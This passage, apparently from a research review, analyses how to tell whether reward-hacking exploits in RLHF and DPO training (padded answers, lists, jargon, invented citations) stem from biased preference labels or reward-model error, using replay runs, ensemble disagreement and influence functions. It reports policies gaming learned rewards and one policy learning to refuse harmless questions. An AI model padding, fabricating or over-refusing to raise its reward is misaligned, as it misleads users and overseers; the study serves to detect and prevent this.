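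An exploit in a replay run does not count as inherited from the original preference data, because the stored pairs carry the proxy's labels, including its errors. Suppose the original labellers have no preference between a long and a short answer of equal quality, but the proxy gives the long one a 60% chance of winning. Tang and colleagues always recorded the response that the proxy rated higher as the winner, so the long answer would win every such pair in the stored data. A policy trained on the replay could then learn from these labels to pad its answers.

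Relabelling the stored pairs with the gold model, or with the original labellers if the data is real, would remove this ambiguity. Only the labels would change. If the policy learned to pad from the proxy's labels but not from the new ones, the proxy's error would be responsible.

### Why an offline exploit does not prove dataset bias

The offline decline that Tang and colleagues found also occurs in other models. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* describes a similar test, again with gold labels. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes over summarisation data. With a weak KL penalty, DPO and most of its variants peaked in win rate after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse.

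DPO-type methods also over-optimise on human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to judge the results against the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for all three losses, although IPO was less affected. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, and the smallest model's win rate declined almost at once.

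The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, so a curve of that shape is not evidence that a policy was trained online. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well. The decline in this experiment could come from human biases that GPT-4 does not share, from errors in training, or from both. The runs with gold labels are better evidence because they rule out those human biases as a cause.

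How can training on fixed pairs favour behaviour that no label supports? The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair and leaves their total probability open. Suppose that the starting policy gives the preferred and the rejected response 10% each and all other responses together 80%. With τ = 0.1, IPO aims for a gap of 5, which means that the preferred response should become 148 times as likely as the other. The following two policies both reach that target exactly:

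| Response | Starting policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 10% | 19.87% | 2% |
| Rejected | 10% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
| All others | 80% | 80% | 97.99% |

Both policies have zero loss on this pair. Policy A does what the labellers would expect, while policy B produces the preferred response less often than it did before training and shifts that probability to responses that nobody compared. If those responses are padded or false, the result looks like an exploit, but it did not come from bias in the preference data.

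Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under conditions that conflicting labels can satisfy, infinitely many policies minimise the loss on a finite dataset while putting probability on responses outside it. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two labels, one for the first response over the second and one for the second over the first. Any policy under which the first two remain equally likely minimises the loss, so the third can have almost any probability.

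They also trained a small neural network on an artificial task, choosing a path through a tree, with a single labelled preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that were not in the training data, although the amount varied widely between repeated DPO runs. Tang and colleagues saw a related effect in language models, where the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training in every type of run, and the drop was largest offline.

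The importance-sampling paper explains why the KL penalty built into DPO doesn't stop this. For small gaps, the DPO loss is approximately

ln 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8

The second term rewards a wider gap, and the squared term limits it. If the current policy wrote the responses, the squared term pushes in the same direction as a true KL penalty. In offline training, the responses come from the starting policy, and the current policy becomes less like it as training continues. The squared term then tends to lower the probability of both labelled responses, which raises the probability of responses outside the data. In a small example with four possible responses, the squared term could push in the opposite direction from the true KL penalty when τ was low.

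The paper's remedy weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, compared with the starting policy, and caps the weight. With a weak penalty, this kept the KL divergence at about 30 nats and prevented the decline. The labels were the same as in ordinary DPO, so the way training used them must have contributed to the problem. But the remedy also works much like early stopping, because pairs lose their influence as the policy moves away from them, so the result does not separately show that moving probability to unlabelled responses caused the harm.

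### Length in offline training

Length is a more familiar exploit, and in offline training it can come from either cause. Rafailov and colleagues used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in the DPO implicit reward length explains, using the trained models' responses to new prompts. Length explained considerably more in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the two larger ones, and more at low KL divergence for all model sizes. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model.

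All three models trained on the same labels. If the smallest model really rewards length more, at least part of that preference must come from reward model error, even though the model never trained against a separate reward model. The evidence for this is weak because the experiment measured the share of variation in reward that length explains, not how strongly each model rewards length. A model that rewards length equally but everything else less would show a higher share. Each model was also tested on its own responses.

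A length penalty changed the relation between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Length was therefore not the only feature involved.

### Why an exploit that grows online may be inherited

An exploit that appears only in the online run can still come from biased labels, because online training can strengthen a label bias whose effect was too rare to notice in the offline run. The second half of the simple inference wrongly treats such an exploit as discovered.

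Zhang and colleagues provide a direct example, one of the few in which researchers counted a named behaviour in both offline and online runs. They used a reward model trained with planted preferences for bold text and lists. It chose the bold version in 83% of matched pairs and the list version in 80%. The offline run again used DPO, training on all 60,000 prompts at once with the starting policy's own responses, ranked by the reward model. One online run split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, with the updated policy writing new responses each time. A second online run used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

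Both online runs produced more bold text and lists than the offline run. The first online round, with 20,000 prompts, had about the same effect as offline training on all 60,000, so the later increase came from continued training on new responses rather than from the number of prompts. The preference labels already favoured formatting, so the exploit came at least partly from the data and increased during online training.

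Zhang and colleagues gave the offline and iterative runs the same number of reward model queries, but the runs differed in how far the policy could move. PPO's KL penalty started at a tenth of DPO's, and the iterative run reset its reference policy after each round. These resets let the effects of successive rounds accumulate. In the padding example, one round of ideal training on the labellers' own preference raises the share of long answers from 50% to 69%. Three rounds with resets would raise it to 92%, even with a reward model that matched that preference perfectly.

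Always marking the response that the proxy scores higher as the winner can have a similar effect, because it turns a 60% preference among labellers into 100% even if the proxy has learned the rate exactly. Sampling the label according to the proxy's predicted probability would preserve the original rate.

The offline run in this experiment also does not fit the simple inference, because its labels came from the reward model. An error in the reward model would have affected both the offline and online runs, so finding the behaviour in both would not have shown that people's preferences caused it.

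Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a similar setup with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a public reward model. In addition to offline and online runs, they did intermediate runs in which the model generating the responses received the latest parameters only every 5 or 10 steps. Responses generally became longer in the online and intermediate runs, which they attribute to the reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher. The offline run trained on responses that the starting model had written beforehand, so the length of its training data does not indicate whether the trained model also began to write longer responses.

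The researchers' main results also cannot show whether a reward exploit comes from the preference data or from reward model error. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the length-corrected win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO and to 83.1% with online DPO. The researchers also selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Both adjustments are sensible for finding a good model, but they hide the exploitation of length that an attribution study would need to measure.

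When the same researchers trained on mathematics with an answer checker as the reward, responses did not generally grow longer, and in some runs they became drastically shorter. Online training therefore doesn't lengthen responses by itself. It still beat offline training, 58.7% to 53.7% on one benchmark, so a higher online score isn't evidence that the policy has exploited a learned reward.

### Reading the outcomes

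A third run makes the comparison more informative, but no pattern of results identifies the cause with certainty. In the table, "offline" means training on the original labels, "online" means training against a proxy fitted to those labels, and "replay" means training on pairs from the online run, shuffled and labeled by the proxy.

| Offline | Online | Replay | Most direct reading | Other readings that fit |
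|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The original labels favoured the behaviour | Offline training and the proxy made the same error |
| Present | Present | Absent | The labels favoured it, but the replay run did not learn it | Separate errors in the offline and online runs |
| Absent | Present | Present | The proxy made an error and passed it on through its labels | The proxy or the labelling rule strengthened a weak bias in the original labels |
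| Absent | Present | Absent | The policy discovered an error by training on its own new responses | An inherited bias grew online, and the replay run learned poorly |
| Present | Absent | Absent | Offline training moved probability to unlabelled responses | The labels favoured the behaviour, but the proxy did not learn this |
| Present or absent | Absent | Present | Training on fixed pairs caused the behaviour | The proxy rewarded it, but the online run did not reinforce it enough |
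| Absent | Absent | Absent | The exploit did not occur | The labels or the proxy favoured it, but no policy found it |

The replay run can miss an exploit that the online run learned easily. Once nearly every response in the online run shows the behaviour, most newly stored pairs have it in both responses and no longer teach the policy to prefer it. The informative pairs come from the middle of the online run, and shuffling spreads them throughout the replay data.

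A finding that the exploit is absent should also come with a detection limit. If none of 300 responses shows the exploit, its true prevalence could still be about 1%. Reporting the prevalence in each run, with its uncertainty, is more useful than reporting only whether the exploit appeared.

Several differences between runs can imitate one of the two causes, so researchers need to match them or at least record them.

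| What to match | How a mismatch misleads | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | A run with more optimisation shows more of any rewarded behaviour | Compare saved checkpoints at the same divergence |
| Training steps | One run stops before a late exploit appears | Train equally long and report the whole course |
| Prompts | Some prompts invite the behaviour more than others | Use the same prompts for training, and the same new ones for testing |
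| Starting model | One policy already shows the behaviour more often | Start every run from the same checkpoint |
| Reference policy | Resets let the policy move further in each round | Keep one reference, or reset it in every run |
| Labelling rule | Always marking the favourite as the winner exaggerates weak preferences | Draw labels at the predicted rates |

Developers often run offline training first and then online training on the resulting model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that the offline stage can affect how much the policy exploits the reward online. An experiment meant to find the source of an exploit should therefore start the online run from the same model as the offline run, not from the model that offline training produced.

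Researchers usually cannot match both KL divergence and training steps, because runs of the same length rarely reach the same KL divergence. KL divergence is the better basis for the main comparison because it limits how much a policy's behaviour can have changed, though it doesn't determine which behaviour changed. Raising the share of responses with padding from 50% to 95% requires only 0.49 nats if nothing else changes, and raising a behaviour from one response in 10,000 to half of them requires 3.9. Two policies at 20 nats could each have made either change, with nearly all of their divergence coming from something else. KL divergences measured from different starting models aren't comparable, as Tang and colleagues point out for policies of different sizes.

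Most of this evidence concerns win rates, which combine all gains and losses in quality. A policy can pad more of its answers and still win more often because its answers have become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues counted a specific exploit offline and online. However, no study seems to have counted one across offline, online and replay runs at equal KL divergence, with the original labels in the offline run.

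## Reward model uncertainty on the policy's own outputs

Developers can also examine an exploit's score without training another policy. They train several reward models on the same preference pairs, score the policy's responses with each one, and measure how much the scores vary. If the reward models disagree strongly about a response, the labels did not determine its score, and a high score from any one model is probably reward model error.

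### Measuring the spread

A group of reward models used in this way is an ensemble. With K models, the ensemble disagreement on a response y to a prompt x is usually the standard deviation of the scores:

u(x, y) = √( Σ (r_k(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² / (K − 1) )

where r_k is the score from model k and r̄ is the average score.

Scores from different models can't be compared directly, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Subtracting that model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt removes the constant.

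Suppose that a policy pads one answer and invents a citation in another. Five reward models give these responses the following leads over a plain answer:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Invented citation | 3.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.63 |

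Training on the average score would favour both behaviours equally. Training on a single model would always favour padding, but it would favour invented citations only with some of the models.

The spread sets a minimum for reward model error. Let ℓ be the label-implied lead of a response. Whatever its value,

average of (r_k − ℓ)² = (r̄ − ℓ)² + average of (r_k − r̄)²

The left side is the average squared error of the reward models, which is at least the variance of their scores. For the invented citation, the root-mean-square error of the five models is therefore at least 1.46, whatever labellers think of invented citations. For the padded answer, the minimum is only 0.06, but the actual error could be much larger because all five models could be wrong by the same amount.

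### Too little data and labellers who disagree

Disagreement among reward models is different from disagreement among labellers. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the term epistemic uncertainty for a model's uncertainty due to its finite dataset. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels, which remains no matter how many labels developers collect. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats the two as separate reasons to distrust a reward.

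If labellers split evenly over thousands of similar pairs, every reward model should learn a gap near zero. The models then agree with each other although the labellers do not. A standard calculation separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Let p_k be the probability that model k gives to one response winning a pair, p̄ the average of these probabilities, and H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) the entropy of a prediction. Then

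H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + disagreement between the models

If every model predicts 50%, the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If half of the models predict 90% and the other half 10%, the total is again 0.69, but 0.37 of it is disagreement.

Noisy labels can still widen the spread in practice. When Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their labels at random, the variance within their ensemble was much higher from the start of policy training. Models trained for several passes over noisy data may each fit different random errors. A wide spread on responses that exploit the reward is therefore more informative if the same models agree on ordinary responses to the same prompts.

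The spread can also be too narrow. Coste and colleagues trained every member on identical data and changed only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Suppose only ten pairs in a dataset provide evidence about length preference, and labellers generally choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The log-odds estimated from ten pairs have a standard error of about 0.65, which is larger than the true gap of 0.405. But all members are trained on the same ten labels, so this sampling error need not appear as disagreement between them. Bootstrapping would reveal more of it, because it trains each member on a different random sample of the pairs.

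### What agreement can hide

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors an ensemble can reveal. In a simple version, each model's error is c + e_k, where c is common to all models and the parts e_k are independent of c and of each other, with equal variance. In the notation used here,

expected u² = Var(e)

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(e) / K

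Every model has the shared error c, so it does not affect their disagreement and averaging does not reduce it. For example, if five models have Var(c) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.1, their expected squared disagreement is 0.1 and the error of their average has a variance of 1.02. With no shared error and Var(e) = 1, their expected squared disagreement rises to 1, but the error variance of their average is only 0.2.

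Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone are not enough to identify the shared error. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The same argument applies to attribution if the label-implied score replaces true quality. If all five models score padded responses 1.5 higher, labellers may prefer padding 82% of the time, which would mean the models have correctly learned a biased preference. Or labellers may be indifferent, which would mean the whole difference is an error that the models share. Distinguishing these cases requires labellers' choices on such responses.

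Reward models in an ensemble can share errors because they share pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten public reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The base models' word probabilities already differed in the same way before preference training. An ensemble built only on Llama could therefore agree on "Freedom" without any support from the preference labels.

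Reward models in ensembles that take little compute to train have even more in common. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and differ only in their output layers, which have about 2,000 trainable parameters each. The ten still gave different scores to the same responses, but a flaw in how the shared network represents a response can affect all of them.

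Afrin and Shihab estimated how strongly the errors of real reward models are correlated. A panel of four had an effective size of about 1.5, meaning that averaging them reduced the error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to an average error correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. Two quality measures with unrelated errors would remove this distortion. The two they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of open-ended quality.

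### Ensembles trained on human labels

The most informative experiment on shared errors is in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose members came from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members shared one pretraining run.

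Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference labels. The reward for the third, summarising news articles, came from classifiers that predict whether a text follows from its source.

On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses from a policy, they disagreed more than half of the time in both preference tasks. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the models increasingly disagreed on how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. Because all of the models learned from the same labels, this growing disagreement shows that reward model error increased on the policy's own outputs.

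Ensembles reduced the damage. Summaries selected by the largest reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger reward model fell most often in runs with a single reward model and least often in runs with a pretrain ensemble.

Several exploits persisted even with pretrain ensembles, the more diverse kind. On the assistant task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and also when it was trained against each of three of the five members alone. In the human data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses. The labels therefore did not favour lists overall, which suggests reward model error. Only pairs matched on content would confirm this, because labellers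 could like lists and still reject many of them for poor content.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. In the preference data for this task, preferred summaries were already slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more. Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as a slight preference that reinforcement learning amplified. The exploit may therefore come partly from the preference data, and the growth alone does not show that the reward models exaggerated the preference.

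Training for factual consistency made the news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. Vague summaries contradict their sources less often, so the classifiers may have scored these summaries correctly by the standard in their labels, which did not include how informative a summary is.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the surviving exploits to extrapolation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose that three models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the score for each extra paragraph. One extra paragraph raises the score by an average of 1, with a disagreement of 0.1, and ten raise it by an average of 10, with a disagreement of 1. Disagreement grows tenfold, but so does the average increase, and all three models still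 score the longer response higher. Researchers should therefore report disagreement relative to the average increase, and also how many members give the behaviour a higher score.

Mixing model families does not guarantee protection either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families as the reward. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K improved at first, then fell with longer training while the average judgement kept rising. An average can rise because all four models share an error or because a few are badly wrong. The spread of their judgements on responses from late in training would help to distinguish these cases.

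### Why simulated labels favoured ensembles

Coste and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion a few months earlier, using labels from a gold model. They compared the average score of five reward models with two more cautious rewards, the lowest of the five scores and the average minus a penalty proportional to their variance. In the example above, the invented citation would get −0.5 from the lowest score and 0.44 from the penalised average with a penalty weight of 0.5. The padded answer would keep a lead of at least 1.4 under either rule.

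With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, both cautious rewards prevented over-optimisation, even with 25% of the labels flipped. In reinforcement learning, they reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Training on the plain average increased the variance between members about 2.5 times with noisy labels and almost three times with clean ones. With noisy labels and the variance penalty, the increase was only about 20%. Under the plain average, the policy had evidently been moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed.

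The labels explain part of the difference between the two studies. With gold labels, every exploit comes from reward model error, and much of that error apparently varied from one seed to another. Human labels can also give all ensemble members the same bias, and being cautious where the members disagree will not remove it.

How quality is measured also matters. The gold model that Coste and colleagues used may have counted length as quality, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues treated length as a possible exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues also judged the trained policies with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data. They found more reward hacking this way than with their larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues tracked scores during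 training, when a policy may not yet have found every way to raise its reward at a given KL divergence.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training five reward models is expensive, and newer methods try to get an uncertainty estimate from one. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave a reward model two outputs per response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score is then a normal distribution instead of a single number, and the predicted chance that response 1 beats response 2 is

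P = average of σ(z), where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂²

σ(z) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. Training needs only ordinary preference pairs, but a single pair does not determine the spread. A mean gap of 1.5 with no spread gives a preference probability of 82%, and so does a mean gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 for each response.

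Sun and colleagues did not use the standard deviation itself as the uncertainty, since it worked less well as a penalty. They measured how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. For two distributions with the same standard deviation s, the overlap is

e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8s²))

In their tests, this uncertainty rose as they reversed up to half of the labels, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary English chat. Five-model ensembles showed neither pattern clearly.

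They then subtracted the uncertainty from the reward while training a Qwen policy with 3 billion parameters. A judge model compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With ensembles, it peaked at 47.0% to 50.3% after 896 steps, and with the new method, at 54.7% after 960 steps. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model also learned to refuse harmless questions, which the new method seemed to prevent in the examples shown.

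These results support the method for training policies, but they are weak evidence about causes. The overlap depends on the means as well as the spread. With s = 1, two responses with equal means overlap completely, while two whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of only 0.14. An exploit with an extreme score can therefore look more certain than an ordinary answer. When half of the labels are reversed, they no longer favour either response, so the means should move closer together and the overlap should rise even if the model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. The refusals may also come from the preference data, since one of the four datasets was about safety and its labels may have favoured caution.

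The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) disagrees with the claim that such a model captures both kinds of uncertainty. It links reward models that output a distribution to randomness in the labels, and links Bayesian reward models, which represent uncertainty about their own parameters, to lack of knowledge. Only lack of knowledge points to reward model error.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an uncertainty interval from a model's errors on held-out data. According to the paper, policies can drift towards responses with high but uncertain scores. Conformal guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, but a policy's responses become less like them during training, so the intervals would need to be checked against new labels on its current responses.

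### When distance and disagreement point in opposite directions

Researchers can also look for extrapolation by measuring how far a response's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the reward model, lies from the embeddings of known data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) did this with reward models trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. It used the Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses, which gives more weight to directions in which those responses vary little. If the starting responses have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second.

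Responses that GPT-4 had marked as reward hacking were clear outliers by this measure, across four language models and 15 datasets. Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, did not separate them. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacking. Distance from the starting policy also shows only that behaviour has changed, so researchers need the distance from the preference data to find out whether the labels covered the new behaviour.

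*Pessimism's Paradox* measured both that distance and disagreement, and the two measures gave opposite results. The researchers used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy at three regularisation strengths (τ in the earlier formulas), then trained each version online against three bootstrapped reward models.

| DPO regularisation strength | Ensemble disagreement | Cosine distance from the preference data |
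|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 1.80 | about 0.175 |
| 1.000 | 2.03 | not reported |
| 2.379 | 2.09 | about 0.163 |

Under stronger regularisation, responses were closer to the reward models' training data, which suggests less extrapolation. But the reward models disagreed more, which suggests that the data constrained their scores less. The paper attributes this to low diversity in the responses.

A simpler explanation is that the distance was a poor measure. It was the cosine distance from the average embedding of the training examples in one standard reward model. A response can be close to that average without resembling any single example. The distance and the disagreement also seem to have been measured at different stages. The paper's outline of the procedure places the distance measurement before online training but includes the disagreement in the results of online training.

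The evidence for any trend is weak. Three conditions fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation cannot support the p-value below 0.05 that the paper reports. The online KL penalty also grew with the DPO setting, so the conditions differed in more than their offline training.

The way the paper measures reward hacking also weakens the claim that stronger regularisation increased it. The measure is the proxy reward minus the true reward, each divided by its starting value. This gap was negative for most of the training, so by this measure the proxy had usually gained less than the true reward, which is the opposite of over-optimisation. The reported damage sums the gap only over the periods when it was positive. In one condition the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the measured starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a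 tiny constant instead.

The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. The entropy of all three policies was between about 0.81 and 0.82 before online training, although stronger regularisation was supposed to make the policy less varied. The derivation in the appendix shows entropy rising with regularisation, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to prove. The opposite readings are a good reason not to substitute embedding distance for disagreement, but they do not show how either relates to exploits.

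### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward

Researchers can also test a suspected flaw in a reward by training a new policy on that reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned alongside a policy, with new comparisons of the policy's behaviour added as it improved. They then froze the reward, trained a new policy on it from a random start, and measured the new policy's true reward. They simulated the labels from the true reward, so any systematic failure came from reward model error.

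One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the original policy trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, with the number of comparisons unchanged, it performed better but the fresh policies performed worse. With 8 million training steps in total, the comparisons came mostly from good runs, while with 1 million they also covered poor and middling behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run had learned too little about how a policy behaves early in training. A developer who looked only at the original policy would have preferred that reward model.

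In a small grid world where the goal was to stay in one of two rooms, the original policies seldom visited the other room. Single reward models sometimes scored parts of that room far too high, and many policies trained from scratch with a single model earned almost no true reward. When the scores of five reward models were averaged, every newly trained policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduced the errors here because they differed between models.

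With a language model, developers can repeat the test by training new policies with different random seeds against the same frozen reward model. If the exploit keeps appearing, the reward model gives it high scores, and the exploit did not come only from the first policy's path through training. The test does not show whether biased preference data or reward model error caused the exploit, because the frozen model contains any bias it learned from the labels as well as its own errors.

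If fresh policies are trained against other members of the ensemble and an exploit returns under some members but not others, it depends at least partly on reward model error, since all members learned from the same labels. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed fit this pattern, because policies trained against only three of the five members produced them at the 50% level. But a policy can miss a behaviour that its reward model favours, so each reward model needs several fresh policies. Those policies cannot start from random parameters as the simulated robot's did, and if they all start from the same language model, they may share a tendency that makes the exploit easy to find.

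## Tracing an exploit to training pairs and retraining without them

Once developers have confirmed, using fresh policies, that a reward model favours an exploit, they can look for the preference pairs, if any, that caused it. They can start by counting how often the labels favour the behaviour. They can also estimate how much each pair contributes, then change the suspected pairs and retrain.

### Counting a feature in labels and in scores

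*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares the choices of people and reward models for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. People and models compared the two rewrites, so any side effect of rewriting should be present in both. Each feature was tested on 100 questions. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because it required expert knowledge.

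Four reward models trained on one public dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, scored the same pairs that people judged. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But the models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. The human figures come from about 90 pairs each, so their margin of error is 8 to 10 percentage points.

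The rewrites did not isolate the features perfectly. The paper's example of a lengthened answer also contains more technical wording and new facts. The printed instruction for removing structure describes removing agreeable language instead. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the 89.5% is not a clean measure of structure.

The researchers also counted features in 2,500 of the original training pairs. When only one response was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The responses in these pairs differ in quality as well as style, so the skews do not directly measure anyone's taste, and many pairs were labelled without any person expressing a preference. Wang and colleagues explain in *Patterning in Practice* that one component of the dataset, Magpie Ultra, took its preferred responses from an instruction-tuned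 model and its rejected ones from a base model. It supplied 22,624 of the 74,508 pairs they used, or 30%. A skew towards lists in those pairs reflects differences in how the two kinds of model write.

The paper's best-known figures are correlations, across the rewritten pairs, between the difference in a feature and which response won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 when the new annotators picked the winner and +0.36 when the reward models did. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. That comparison is right about the size of the correlations but leaves out their opposite signs, which mean that people, on average, slightly disfavoured the features the reward models favoured.

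Neither correlation uses the labels the reward models were trained on, so the contrast shows only that the models disagree with the new annotators. That disagreement could come from reward model error, or the models could have accurately learned labels that these annotators would reject. A third correlation, computed on the 2,500 training pairs, helps separate the two explanations. For jargon, it was higher than among the new annotators. The reward models' 47.5% also lies between the annotators' 20.9% and the training labels' 54.4%, so the disagreement over jargon may come largely from the data.

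For length, the correlation in the training data was close to that of the new annotators, who mostly chose the shorter version. This makes the labels a less likely cause of the reward models' preference for longer answers, and reward model error a more likely one. The paper interprets the overall pattern as amplification, but if the labels did not favour length, there was no preference to amplify. Confounding or a bias in the base models would better explain the length result.

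### Training on corrective pairs

The same researchers then tried to remove the preferences. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither response had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in 250 ordinary examples for the structure and jargon features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

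| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

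Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. The models clearly moved closer to people only on vagueness and jargon. They chose longer answers less often, but there is little sign that they agreed with people on more individual pairs.

Every corrective pair adds the feature to a response that had already lost. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model to penalise the feature, whereas training on ties would teach it to ignore the feature. This may be why the models' preference for structure and agreement also fell, although they had not favoured either more than people did.

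As with other successful fixes, the improvement on jargon and vagueness doesn't show where those preferences came from. To test the cause, developers have to change the original training pairs and retrain from the same starting model.

### Estimating the influence of each pair

Before changing any pairs, developers need to know which ones matter. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated this for reward models. An influence function predicts how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method requires a target set, a small collection of pairs whose labels express the desired behaviour. The influence of training pair i on the loss over the target set is

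influence(i) = −∇L_targetᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_i

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the pair's loss, and ∇L_target is the gradient of the loss on the target set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on the target set. Removing the pair from a dataset of n pairs changes the target loss by about −influence(i)/n.

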